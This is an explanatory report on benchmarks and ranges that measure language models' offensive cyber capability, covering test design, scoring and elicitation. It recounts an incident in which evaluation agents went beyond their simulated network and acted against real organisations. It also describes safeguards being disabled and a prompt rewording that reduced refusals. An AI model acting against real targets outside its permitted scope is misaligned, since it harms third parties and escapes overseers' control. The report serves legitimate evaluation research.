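# Public datasets for testing the hacking capabilities of language models

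## What these tests are for and how a test set works

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, and much of the skill needed to write software is also needed to break it. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems without the owner's consent. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers measure this ability in each new model with sets of tasks that range from single quiz questions to simulated company networks. Some of these sets are public, so anyone can download them and test a model on them.

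Such tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do serious harm or help a person do it. Developers use high scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as those in mathematics, to advertise a model, but a high score in hacking is a reason to restrict it. The more serious error is a score that is too low, because people then release the model without knowing how well it can hack.

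These tests respond to a worry that AI is making hacking expertise easier to obtain. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two British ministers to business leaders, wrote that the most serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new models could now do some of those people's work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding tool to extort 17 organisations within a month. In another case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a state-sponsored spying campaign. Testing is an attempt to find out what models can do before such attacks happen.

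### Decisions that depend on the result

The most visible decision is whether to release a model at all. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only as a "gated research preview" to participants in Project Glasswing, a consortium for hardening existing software. The company still published its test results in a 244-page model card, which was its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic later released Fable 5, a model built on Mythos. The hacking ability was still there, but Anthropic had added safeguards that, according to Fortune (2026), were meant to keep users from Mythos's full capabilities.

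Developers also write down in advance how they should respond to each level of ability. OpenAI's framework, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, has a "High" level for a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. Responses across the industry include limiting who may use a model, guarding its parameters, training it to refuse and filtering its output. Jackson and colleagues criticise the levels for being yes-or-no cut-offs and for relying on words such as "meaningful" and "significant" that the frameworks leave undefined. A test score therefore seldom settles which level a model has reached, and someone still has to judge whether a given success rate on a given test set amounts to "Critical".

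Governments use test results to warn people. In their letter of 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis asked every business to attend to basic security. They based the letter on a test of Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The letter's tone goes further than the test supports. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it had already been given access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The letter left out these limits. It also told businesses that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives what is probably the same estimate as a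 doubling every 4.7 months in the length of task that models could complete, within one suite of narrow tasks. The Record reported that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and others thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat.

By December some of those limits no longer applied. AISI had built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took the result as support for OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the model, which OpenAI had already launched by then. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on computer security, published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands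 a response* (2026). In August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### One item from start to finish

A test set consists of items, each of which is a question or task with a rule for scoring it. In an invented example, the item's author sets up a small server with a deliberate fault and puts a random string of characters, called the flag, in a file that only the server's administrator should be able to read. A security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string is called a capture-the-flag (CTF) task. Human security competitions used this format long before it was used to test language models.

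The item starts with a short instruction to recover a secret string from a server and submit it. The instruction includes the server's address, the tools available and the limits on the attempt. The tester runs the server as a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, alongside a second virtual machine from which the model makes its attempt. The tester isolates the pair from other systems, and can wipe both machines and start again from an identical copy.

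A language model only produces text. To attempt the task it needs a scaffold, a program that takes the commands the model writes, runs them on the second machine and feeds the output back. The model, the scaffold and tools such as a command line together make an agent, which can act over many steps. The agent looks around, tries something, reads the error message and tries something else, perhaps hundreds of times. An attempt ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget, which testers usually count in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

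An attempt counts as a success if the submitted string matches the flag, and as a failure otherwise. This scoring is convenient because no expert has to read the transcript, but it does not show how the agent obtained the string.

Testers repeat each item because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For its harder CTF tasks, AISI averages five attempts, each of up to 50 million tokens. Three flags in five attempts would give the invented item a success rate of 60%, and a chart would show the mean rate over all items of similar difficulty. Five attempts can still miss an ability the model has. If a model solves an item one time in ten, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten attempts, the chance is still about 35%.

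A CTF task tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion combines many. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal. AISI's range The Last Ones, the one behind the April letter, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. An agent on a range is scored by how far it gets on average and how often it finishes, and the two scores can give different impressions. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on this range in July 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, well behind the leading American models, but finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The average is better for comparing models, but the single completed attack is probably more important to someone defending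 a network like this one, since an attacker can also try ten times.

CAISI combines a model's results on many items into one score by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 9) would have odds of 10 to 9, slightly better than even, if its score were 400 points higher.

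An item's instruction and environment can both go badly wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of July 2026 in which the agents had open access to the internet so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and took action against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. No agent tried to break into AISI's own systems, and the agents got out through the internet access that the testers had given them. In some runs, a misconfigured instruction also implied that the task had no solution within its intended limits, but this was only part of the explanation, since agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access and has added checks that every task can be solved by the route its author intended.

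### Ability, safeguards and elicitation

The models that the public uses have safeguards. They are trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters, often called classifiers, block dangerous exchanges. If an agent fails the invented item with these safeguards on, it may have been unable to find the fault, or it may have declined to look. A compliance test measures whether a model agrees to a harmful request, so the safeguards have to stay on. A tester who wants to measure ability has to keep the safeguards from interfering, usually by arrangement with the developer. In their July comparison, AISI and CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards disabled. The problem hardly arose with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

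Because safeguards fail, these tests measure capabilities that ordinary customers cannot reach. Users find ways around safeguards, thieves may steal a model's parameters, and anyone who holds the parameters of an open-weight model (one that the developer offers for download) can train it to stop refusing requests. A developer also needs to know what a model can do without safeguards to decide how strong the safeguards must be. However, the results are easy to misread. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its figures do not reflect how the models perform in public use, with safeguards on.

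Switching off safeguards is only the first part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A better scaffold or a larger budget can let the same model solve a task it had failed. For example, AISI estimates that six tasks in its narrow suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but not the sixth. When AISI lifted the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt as well. Someone who saw only the capped result could have wrongly concluded that this task was at the edge of the model's ability.

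Failures can mislead in other ways. Mythos Preview at first could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure provided almost no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

One legitimate success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the scaffold and budget it was given. A failure is stronger evidence that the model cannot do the task if the testers tried hard to elicit the ability. How hard they should try depends on what attackers could do. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that the resources for elicitation should be extrapolated to those available to the relevant threat actors.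 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the framework a fairly good mark for this, 75%, but criticizes it for not specifying those resources. They need not be large. By Constantin's account, the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, which nearly any criminal could afford.

AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens even though it knows the cap understates what models can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that the suite could no longer measure the length of task they can manage. A fixed set-up also lets AISI compare this year's models with older ones. This is sensible for tracking a trend but wrong for deciding whether a model is safe to release, so readers need to know which purpose a score was meant for.

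### Public or private, community-built or merely published

A test set is public if outsiders can obtain and run its items, and private if the owner withholds them. A set is still private if only a description of it has been published. For example, readers of a technical report on a cyber range may learn how many machines it has and what protects them, but they can't test a model on the range without the machines. Owners can also publish most of a set and keep the rest private.

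A community-built test set takes its items from many contributors who do not work for the organiser, typically through an open call, and often relies on them to check one another's work. Such a set need not be public, though people tend to confuse the two properties, perhaps because open-source software usually has both. ExploitBench, one of the sets on which CAISI tested Kimi K3, is public but comes from a single university, Carnegie Mellon. An organiser could also invite hundreds of security professionals to submit puzzles, pay for the good ones and keep the collection private.

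Many test sets are neither public nor built through an open call. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a process for benchmarking advanced models that would be classified, and so closed to the public. AISI developed Zero Energy with chosen partners rather than through an open call. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

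Whether a test set is published determines who can rerun it and check a claimed score, and also who can train a model on the answers. Community building affects what the set contains, because a wider group of people decides which skills to test. An argument for one is therefore not necessarily an argument for the other. Even governments with private test sets use public ones. For example, because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests, and the overall cyber score that CAISI published for the model came entirely from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench.

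## Kinds of test item and what a correct answer shows

CAISI's score for Kimi K3 was based on 41 tasks, and it means little unless the reader knows what they were. Test sets that have similar names and produce similar percentage scores can contain exam questions, requests for malicious code, puzzles, faults in real software or whole simulated networks. Construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers claim, is hard to achieve in this field because testers cannot have a model attack real organisations and count the break-ins. Every item is a substitute for a real attack, and the inexpensive substitutes are usually the least realistic.

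Security researchers had this problem before language models. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) compared studies of software that detects network intruders. One study reported 99.9% accuracy for random forest, an older machine-learning method, and 98% for neural networks, while others ranked neural networks first. Le argues that the results differed because the studies were designed differently, and that such differences can change an accuracy figure by more than the gap between the methods.

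### Knowledge questions

The simplest kind of item is a multiple-choice question. *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 11,000 of them from more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers. Other models and human experts then removed bad questions, such as those with two right answers or outdated answers. The final set has 10,000 questions with four options each, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Experts fully validated only two smaller sets, of 80 and 500 questions, and the team estimates that 2 to 3% of the full set is still faulty.

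Thirty volunteers took the 80-question version and were not supposed to look anything up. The researchers disqualified two beginners with suspiciously high scores, who turned out to have used GPT-3.5. The 19 participants with security experience averaged 72%, and the best of them got 88.75%, compared with 96.25% for GPT-4o.

A high score shows that a model can recognise correct statements about security in general, but much of that knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 questions are about penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a system to find its weaknesses, while 1,500 are about compliance and disaster recovery. A low score doesn't always show a lack of knowledge. A model that knew nothing could get about 25% by guessing, but Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini got 5%, probably because it wasn't giving its answers in a form that the scoring program could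 read.

Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) built *CyberCertBench* from professional certification exam questions. They collected the questions from websites where candidates share them, removed duplicates and checked the answer keys by hand. Some questions have several correct options, and a model gets the point only if it picks all of them and no others. They used 80%, a typical pass mark for these exams, as the human standard. The best models they tested, from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, met that standard on general networking. On questions about configuring one vendor's security products, the highest score was 62.4%.

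The models also did badly on questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 43 of 53 questions right (81%), and it would have failed with one more wrong answer. Keppler and colleagues point out that candidates tend to share the questions they found difficult or surprising, so the sample may not resemble a real exam.

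The tasks in CTIBench are closer to a real job, cyber threat intelligence, which is the gathering and analysis of information about attackers. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a model has to match known flaws to categories of weakness, predict how severe a flaw is, and name the group behind an incident. It also has to identify which techniques in a report are listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour.

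Some of these answers are lists, which can be partly right. CTIBench uses both exact matching and F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model found). If a report describes four techniques and a model lists five, of which three are correct, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 67%, while exact matching would score the same list zero.

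*CTIConnect* (2025) criticises CTIBench for making models answer from memory, when analysts routinely look things up. There is also some evidence that this kind of score does not show how well a model would do the job. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes CyberThreat-Eval, a test that follows a real analyst's workflow. Models had to sort 488 articles by relevance, follow up leads and draft a report, and analysts judged the results. Good performance on structured questions did not predict good performance on this work. The workflow came from a single organisation, so the finding may not hold everywhere, but it is plausible, since a structured question supplies the relevant text, which an analyst would first have to find. Both tests cover defenders' work, so a good score on CTIBench is even weaker evidence that a model can carry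 out attacks.

### Requests for malicious code

An item in a compliance test is a harmful request, such as a prompt for a program that secretly records what someone types. There is no answer key, so a person, a program or another language model reads the response and decides whether the tested model refused. Meta's CyberSecEval family of test sets includes such requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews it along with twelve other public collections, which hold between 100 and 12,662 prompts each. Some authors write their prompts by hand, and others generate them from templates or add wording meant to get around a model's refusals.

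Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable. One reason is that models treat a request to explain malware differently from a request to write it. In the reviewers' own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, every model refused explanations more often than code, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. A model's refusal rate can therefore depend heavily on the mix of prompts. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 45% of requests for code would refuse 85% of a collection in which four-fifths of the prompts were for explanations and the rest for code, but 55% if those proportions were reversed.

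The judging is also hard to trust, because none of the thirteen collections came with Fleiss' kappa or a similar statistic, which measures how far several judges agree beyond chance. Two judges can easily disagree about a response that begins with a warning and then supplies half of the code. Without such a statistic, nobody can tell whether a gap of a few points between two models comes from the models or from the judges.

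The label "code security" is also confusing, because many sets that carry it test whether a model accidentally writes unsafe code when a user asks for something harmless, which has nothing to do with refusal. CyberSecEval includes several kinds of test, and Keppler and colleagues list it with the sets that measure knowledge and practical ability. Anyone who quotes a result from it should say which part the result comes from.

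A model's response to a harmful request shows whether its safeguards worked against one wording of that request. Neither refusing nor complying is evidence of ability, because a model that agrees to write ransomware may write a program that does not run.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Nobody has to judge the response to a CTF task. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 568 challenges from New York University's annual student and professional competition. They validated 200 of these, from 2017 to 2023, by manually checking that each still ran, because software that worked in 2017 often no longer installs. Each challenge comes with a file that contains its description and its flag, and the agent sees only the description. The agent can run commands, use tools for analysing compiled programs, check a candidate flag or give up.

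The team gave each of five models five attempts per challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Even under this lenient scoring rule, GPT-4, the best-performing model, solved only about ten of the 200 challenges. Mixtral and LLaMA 3, the two open-weight models, solved none.

Shao and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause, which a success rate alone doesn't show. GPT-3.5 gave up in 47% of its failures and reached its text length limit in another 25%. In 11% it failed to connect to the challenge, so those failures are little evidence of whether it could have solved it.

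A flag is good evidence that the agent found and used a weakness, provided it did not get the flag some other way. But a CTF task is guaranteed to contain a weakness that somebody put there and that can be found, and a real target is not.

### Cybench

The most widely used set of this kind is probably Cybench, which Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built at Stanford University. It has 40 tasks from four competitions: 17 from the security company Hack The Box, 12 from SekaiCTF and 9 from GlacierCTF, both hobbyist competitions, and 2 from HKCert, a Hong Kong government competition.

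The researchers wanted professional-level tasks, since earlier sets had drawn on contests for school and university students. They also chose recent tasks, from 2022 to 2024, because these were less likely to be in models' training data. They rated candidate competitions on how many challenges still worked, how easy these were to run, and how good the published solutions were. Of the 40 tasks, 16 are about cryptography, 8 about websites, 6 about working out what a compiled program does, 4 about forensics, and 2 about exploiting flaws in running software. The other 4 are miscellaneous. An average over the whole set therefore gives cryptography eight times the weight of software exploitation, which few readers would expect of a "hacking score".

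Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is more objective than the points in NYU CTF Bench, which organisers assign in advance, but some of the times are estimates. Hack The Box had not published its times, so the researchers worked them out from the records of the eight teams that had solved every task. They inferred one of the HKCert times from announcements in a chat channel. The fastest of the nearly 4,500 teams that entered the Hack The Box competition is also not typical, so a task with a time of 11 minutes could take an ordinary professional much longer.

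Each task has a script that solves it, which runs automatically to confirm that the task works. Cases where an agent obtains the flag without solving the task are harder to catch. The researchers found a few by reading through the agents' runs. In one early version, an agent got into the target through the software hosting the test, without attacking the target over the network. The researchers closed that route by isolating the two machines from each other.

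Because many tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, the researchers also broke them into subtasks, which are short-answer questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the weakness. The last question always asks for the flag. This produces three scores. The unguided score counts the flags that the agent recovered without the questions, and the subtask-guided score counts those it recovered with them. The subtask score is the share of all questions that it answered correctly. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, so it received a subtask-guided score of 100% and a subtask score of 80%.

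Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. These are the results for three of them, with one attempt per task except where stated:

| Model | Unguided | Unguided, best of three attempts | Subtask-guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | not tested | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Each model comes first on one of the three scores. The large gap on subtasks between o1-preview and GPT-4o came mostly from how often each model submitted an answer. o1-preview answered 78% of the questions and GPT-4o only 49%, but the answers they submitted were right at similar rates, 60% for o1-preview and 58% for GPT-4o. Without guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved two more of the 40 tasks than GPT-4o, but this lead disappeared when both models had three attempts. The lead returned with a different scaffold,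 which let the agent type into a live terminal, as Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%.

Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. This result was partly due to the set-up, in which each agent had at most 15 steps and retained only the last three in memory. For seven of the eight models, the set-up allowed at most about 120,000 tokens per attempt. AISI's current allowance of 50 million is roughly 400 times that.

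These results are now out of date. In April 2025 the best score on Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard* was 25%. A year later Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks it tried, in all ten attempts at each. Limits in Anthropic's own infrastructure kept it from running the other five tasks. The company said that the set was no longer informative enough about frontier models. It also found that its grading had marked some correct submissions as wrong, even though grading only requires comparing two strings, and it revised the scores of older models.

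A test set can hide real differences between models when every strong model scores near 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this is one reason some people thought GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests in the early comparisons, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into working attacks.

### Real vulnerabilities

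Some datasets use flaws in real software that researchers have already found and usually fixed. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, an agent gets a general description of a weakness in an open-source project and has to reproduce it. Anthropic measured success rates of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, with one attempt per task. The code wasn't written as a puzzle, so a success is better evidence of ability with real software than a flag from a competition. It does not show that the model would have found the flaw without the description.

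Anthropic's own test with the Firefox browser measures whether a model can exploit a flaw, not just find one. The model starts from 50 groups of crashes in an outdated version of Firefox and gets five attempts at each, 250 in all. An attempt earns a full mark for complete control of the program, half a mark for partial control, and nothing otherwise. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that half of the attempts gained complete control and the rest earned nothing, or that every attempt gained only partial control. These results would mean very different things to a defender, so the average should be reported with the number of attempts that earned each mark.

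Anthropic also found that almost all the successful attempts among the 250 relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from, so the attempts are less varied than they sound. The company therefore reran the test without those bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and across both versions it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 used one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the two bugs removed. Anthropic's guess is that Sonnet could see that they were promising, wasted its attempts on them, and looked harder at the others once they were gone. A model's score can therefore rise when its best opportunities are removed, which makes it harder to treat the score as a level of ability. Even a full score does not demonstrate a real attack on a browser, because the test leaves out Firefox's sandbox, which confines a compromised page.

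Developers are moving towards this kind of test. When Anthropic summarised the results for its later model Mythos 5.1, it named the Firefox test, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym, but no CTF set. Other tests combine attack and defence, such as Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which scores models on finding security bugs and patching them. A model called Wonder led on 5 November with 80%. Because patching is a defensive skill, this score does not measure offensive ability alone.

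### Ranges

A range is the closest that testers can safely get to a real intrusion. Its builders give it the kinds of faults that real companies have. Anthropic says the private ranges on which outside testers tried Mythos Preview had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An agent that completes a range shows that it can work out what to do next, carry what it learns from one machine to another and recover from mistakes. Completing a range that has no defensive tools, such as these, does not show that the agent could avoid being caught.

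A failure on a range is hard to interpret because one bad step can end the attempt. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting through each step and could not retry, its chance of finishing would be 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, it would be 72%. This calculation is only illustrative, since real agents can retry and real steps are not independent. But it shows how a model could do very well on separate tasks and still rarely finish a range, and how a small gain in reliability could look like a sudden leap.

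The choice of test can also change how far one model appears to be behind another. As of June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, but on another kind of test it was level with Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6.

### When the tests disagree

The open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B got 92.5% on the 80 questions of CyberMetric, more than any of the human participants whose scores counted, but solved none of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench. GPT-4o shows a similar gap, with 96.25% on the CyberMetric questions and 12.5% on its first unguided run through Cybench. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer with three wrong ones, whereas an agent in a CTF task has to work out which part of what it knows is relevant and then act on it correctly many times in a row.

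Mixtral also agreed to tasks and then produced useless answers. Shao and colleagues saw no model refuse on ethical grounds, and they classed all of Mixtral's failures as wrong answers. This behaviour would have counted as dangerous on a compliance test, but it scored zero on their capability test. Part of that score may reflect difficulty with tools rather than with hacking, because Mixtral had no built-in way of using tools and the researchers' software had to translate for it. Mixtral therefore seems to have been harmless as an agent in that set-up, though someone who built a better set-up might have got more out of it.

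A model may also refuse a task it could do. Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, has safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic offers the same model to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted. The flag comparison scores both refusals and failed attempts as zero, so a tester who ran a CTF set on Fable 5 would have to read the transcripts and count refusals separately.

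Even without such a deliberate block, the wording of a prompt can affect whether a model refuses a task, and so affect a test meant to measure skill. During early trials of Cybench, some models declined tasks for ethical reasons. Zhang and colleagues then added a line to the prompt telling the agent that it was a security expert assessing a system, and after that only two Claude models refused any tasks.

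### Counting repeated attempts

When a model gets several attempts at a task, reports often give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@10 of about 65% and a pass@30 of about 96%. The same model can therefore look weak or nearly perfect, depending on the k a report uses.

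Applying this formula to an average over many tasks can give the wrong result. Suppose one model solves every task in a set 10% of the time, and another solves a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never. Both have an average pass@1 of 10%. With ten attempts per task, the first model's score rises to 65%, but the second's stays at 10% because more attempts don't help with tasks it can't do. Testers have to run the extra attempts to tell which kind of model they have.

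The appropriate rule depends on the attacker the tester has in mind. An attacker who can retry with little effort and without being noticed needs only one success, so pass@k with a large k is the better guide. If the first failed attempt would set off an alarm, pass@1 matters more. A company that wants to use a model for its own security work may want a stricter standard, success on every attempt. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

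Results scored under different rules often appear side by side. The essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 100% on Cybench and 66% on CyberGym, but the Cybench score is pass@30 and the CyberGym score is pass@1, so some of the gap could come from the difference in scoring. Anthropic reported pass@1 on both sets for Mythos Preview, which scored 100% on Cybench and 83% on CyberGym, so CyberGym does seem to be harder.

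## How coverage is chosen

Cybench and CyberGym differ in the skills they test as well as in difficulty. In Cybench, 40% of the tasks are about cryptography, while every CyberGym task uses a flaw in open-source software. Coverage is how much of the range of relevant skills a dataset's tasks sample, and it can greatly change the score of the same model. A hypothetical model that solves 80% of cryptography tasks and 20% of all others would score 44% on a dataset with Cybench's share of cryptography tasks, but 23% if that share were 5%.

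Choosing coverage is a sampling problem. Test makers have to decide which skills count as hacking, how to divide them into categories, and how many items to give each category. The overall score is then w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each w is a category's share of the items and each p is the model's success rate in that category. There is no complete list of hacking skills to sample from, so test makers borrow or invent a scheme for dividing up the field.

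### Competition categories and stages of an attack

CTF sets usually keep the categories of the competitions they came from, such as cryptography, websites and forensics. These categories suit a contest because each team member can specialise in one. But organisers want puzzles that are self-contained and interesting to solve, so the mix of tasks does not reflect how attackers spend their time.

The techniques most often needed in NYU CTF Bench differ from those most common in reports of real attacks. *CRAKEN* (2025), a paper on a hacking agent, lists how many of the benchmark's challenges call for each technique in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The most common, with 36 challenges, is exploiting a flaw in a program on a user's computer to run code there. The top seven techniques account for 128 challenges. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*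 (2026) maps reports of real attacks to the same catalogue. Its five most common techniques are bringing tools onto a compromised machine, encrypting data (as ransomware does), disguising files, phishing, and sending stolen data out through the attacker's control channel. None of these is among the top seven in NYU CTF Bench. Attack reports are also a biased sample, since they cover only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. Still, a score on NYU CTF Bench is weak evidence of how well a model can do most of the work these reports describe.

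Test makers can instead divide an attack into stages. A well-known framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven. The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software or documents (weaponisation), gets them to the target (delivery), triggers a weakness (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), sets up remote control (command and control), and finally steals, encrypts or destroys something (actions on objectives). A test maker who assigns every item to a stage will quickly notice if nearly all fall under exploitation. The stages are broad, though. Reading a company's staff directory and mapping its network both count as reconnaissance, but a language model could be good at one and bad at the other.

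### The ATT&CK catalogue

ATT&CK divides the field much more finely. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released it publicly in 2015 and issues a new version about twice a year. Its tactics are attackers' aims, such as getting into a network, and its techniques are ways of achieving them, such as phishing. Many techniques have sub-techniques. Version 15.1 was current from April to October 2024, according to MITRE's *Version History*. Its part on ordinary company systems had 14 tactics, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques, and separate parts covered mobile phones and industrial equipment.

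Many security teams already use the catalogue, so they can act on results that follow its headings. But its entries differ in size, from a single command to weeks of work, and attackers use some constantly and others hardly ever. The dataset of attack reports covers 269 of the 697 entries in the catalogue at the time, or about 39%.

A record of observed behaviour also lags behind new kinds of attack, because it can include them only after they have happened. This is a problem if AI makes a previously impractical technique worthwhile. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure that had already taken place.

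### The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a test set directly from ATT&CK. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) describes 15 original challenges intended to represent all the skills relevant to offensive hacking. Each challenge turns one technique into a CTF task in an isolated environment. In the challenge for the tactic Discovery, for instance, the agent must find every user account on a machine, including a deleted one.

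The team chose techniques using a security expert's ratings of every entry in the catalogue for relevance and difficulty of simulation. The expert gave the worst difficulty rating to techniques that needed simulated people. This was a sensible way to build a first version, but it skews the sample towards attacks on machines. The set does include a phishing challenge, but the simulated victim opens every link that arrives by email, so the agent has to get the technical part right without having to persuade anyone.

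The team says it tested 14 models, but its list has 15. It used 80 configurations across these models, varying details such as the prompt and the required format for the agent's commands. Each model generally had at least ten attempts at a challenge in each configuration.

The format a model uses to mark commands can greatly affect its score. A scaffold has to identify which part of a model's text is a command, so testers prompt the model to mark commands in a common format for structured text, such as XML or JSON. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON. Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 performed about the same in every format, and the team found no straightforward reason for the difference between models. A tester who had used only JSON would have greatly underestimated GPT-4o's hacking ability.

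Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 59%, and GPT-4o came second. OpenAI's o1 models did badly, largely because their safety filters stopped them. These results are from 2024 and don't measure current models, but they show that which model did better depended on the challenge. On a challenge that involved detecting a debugger, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on every attempt and GPT-4o on 43% of attempts. On a challenge about running code on another machine, GPT-4o succeeded and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Completion rates differed between challenges by far more than chance would explain, so a different set of 15 challenges could well have changed the models' ranking.

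The team also counted how many challenges each model could solve in principle, meaning at least once in any configuration. Like pass@k, this count favours models with more attempts. In the results for the best configurations, each combination of model and challenge had between 10 and 228 runs.

### What 15 items can cover

The team says the set covers all 14 tactics in the catalogue. If each of the 15 challenges covers a different entry, the set covers about 7.4% of the 202 main techniques and 2.4% of all 637 entries.

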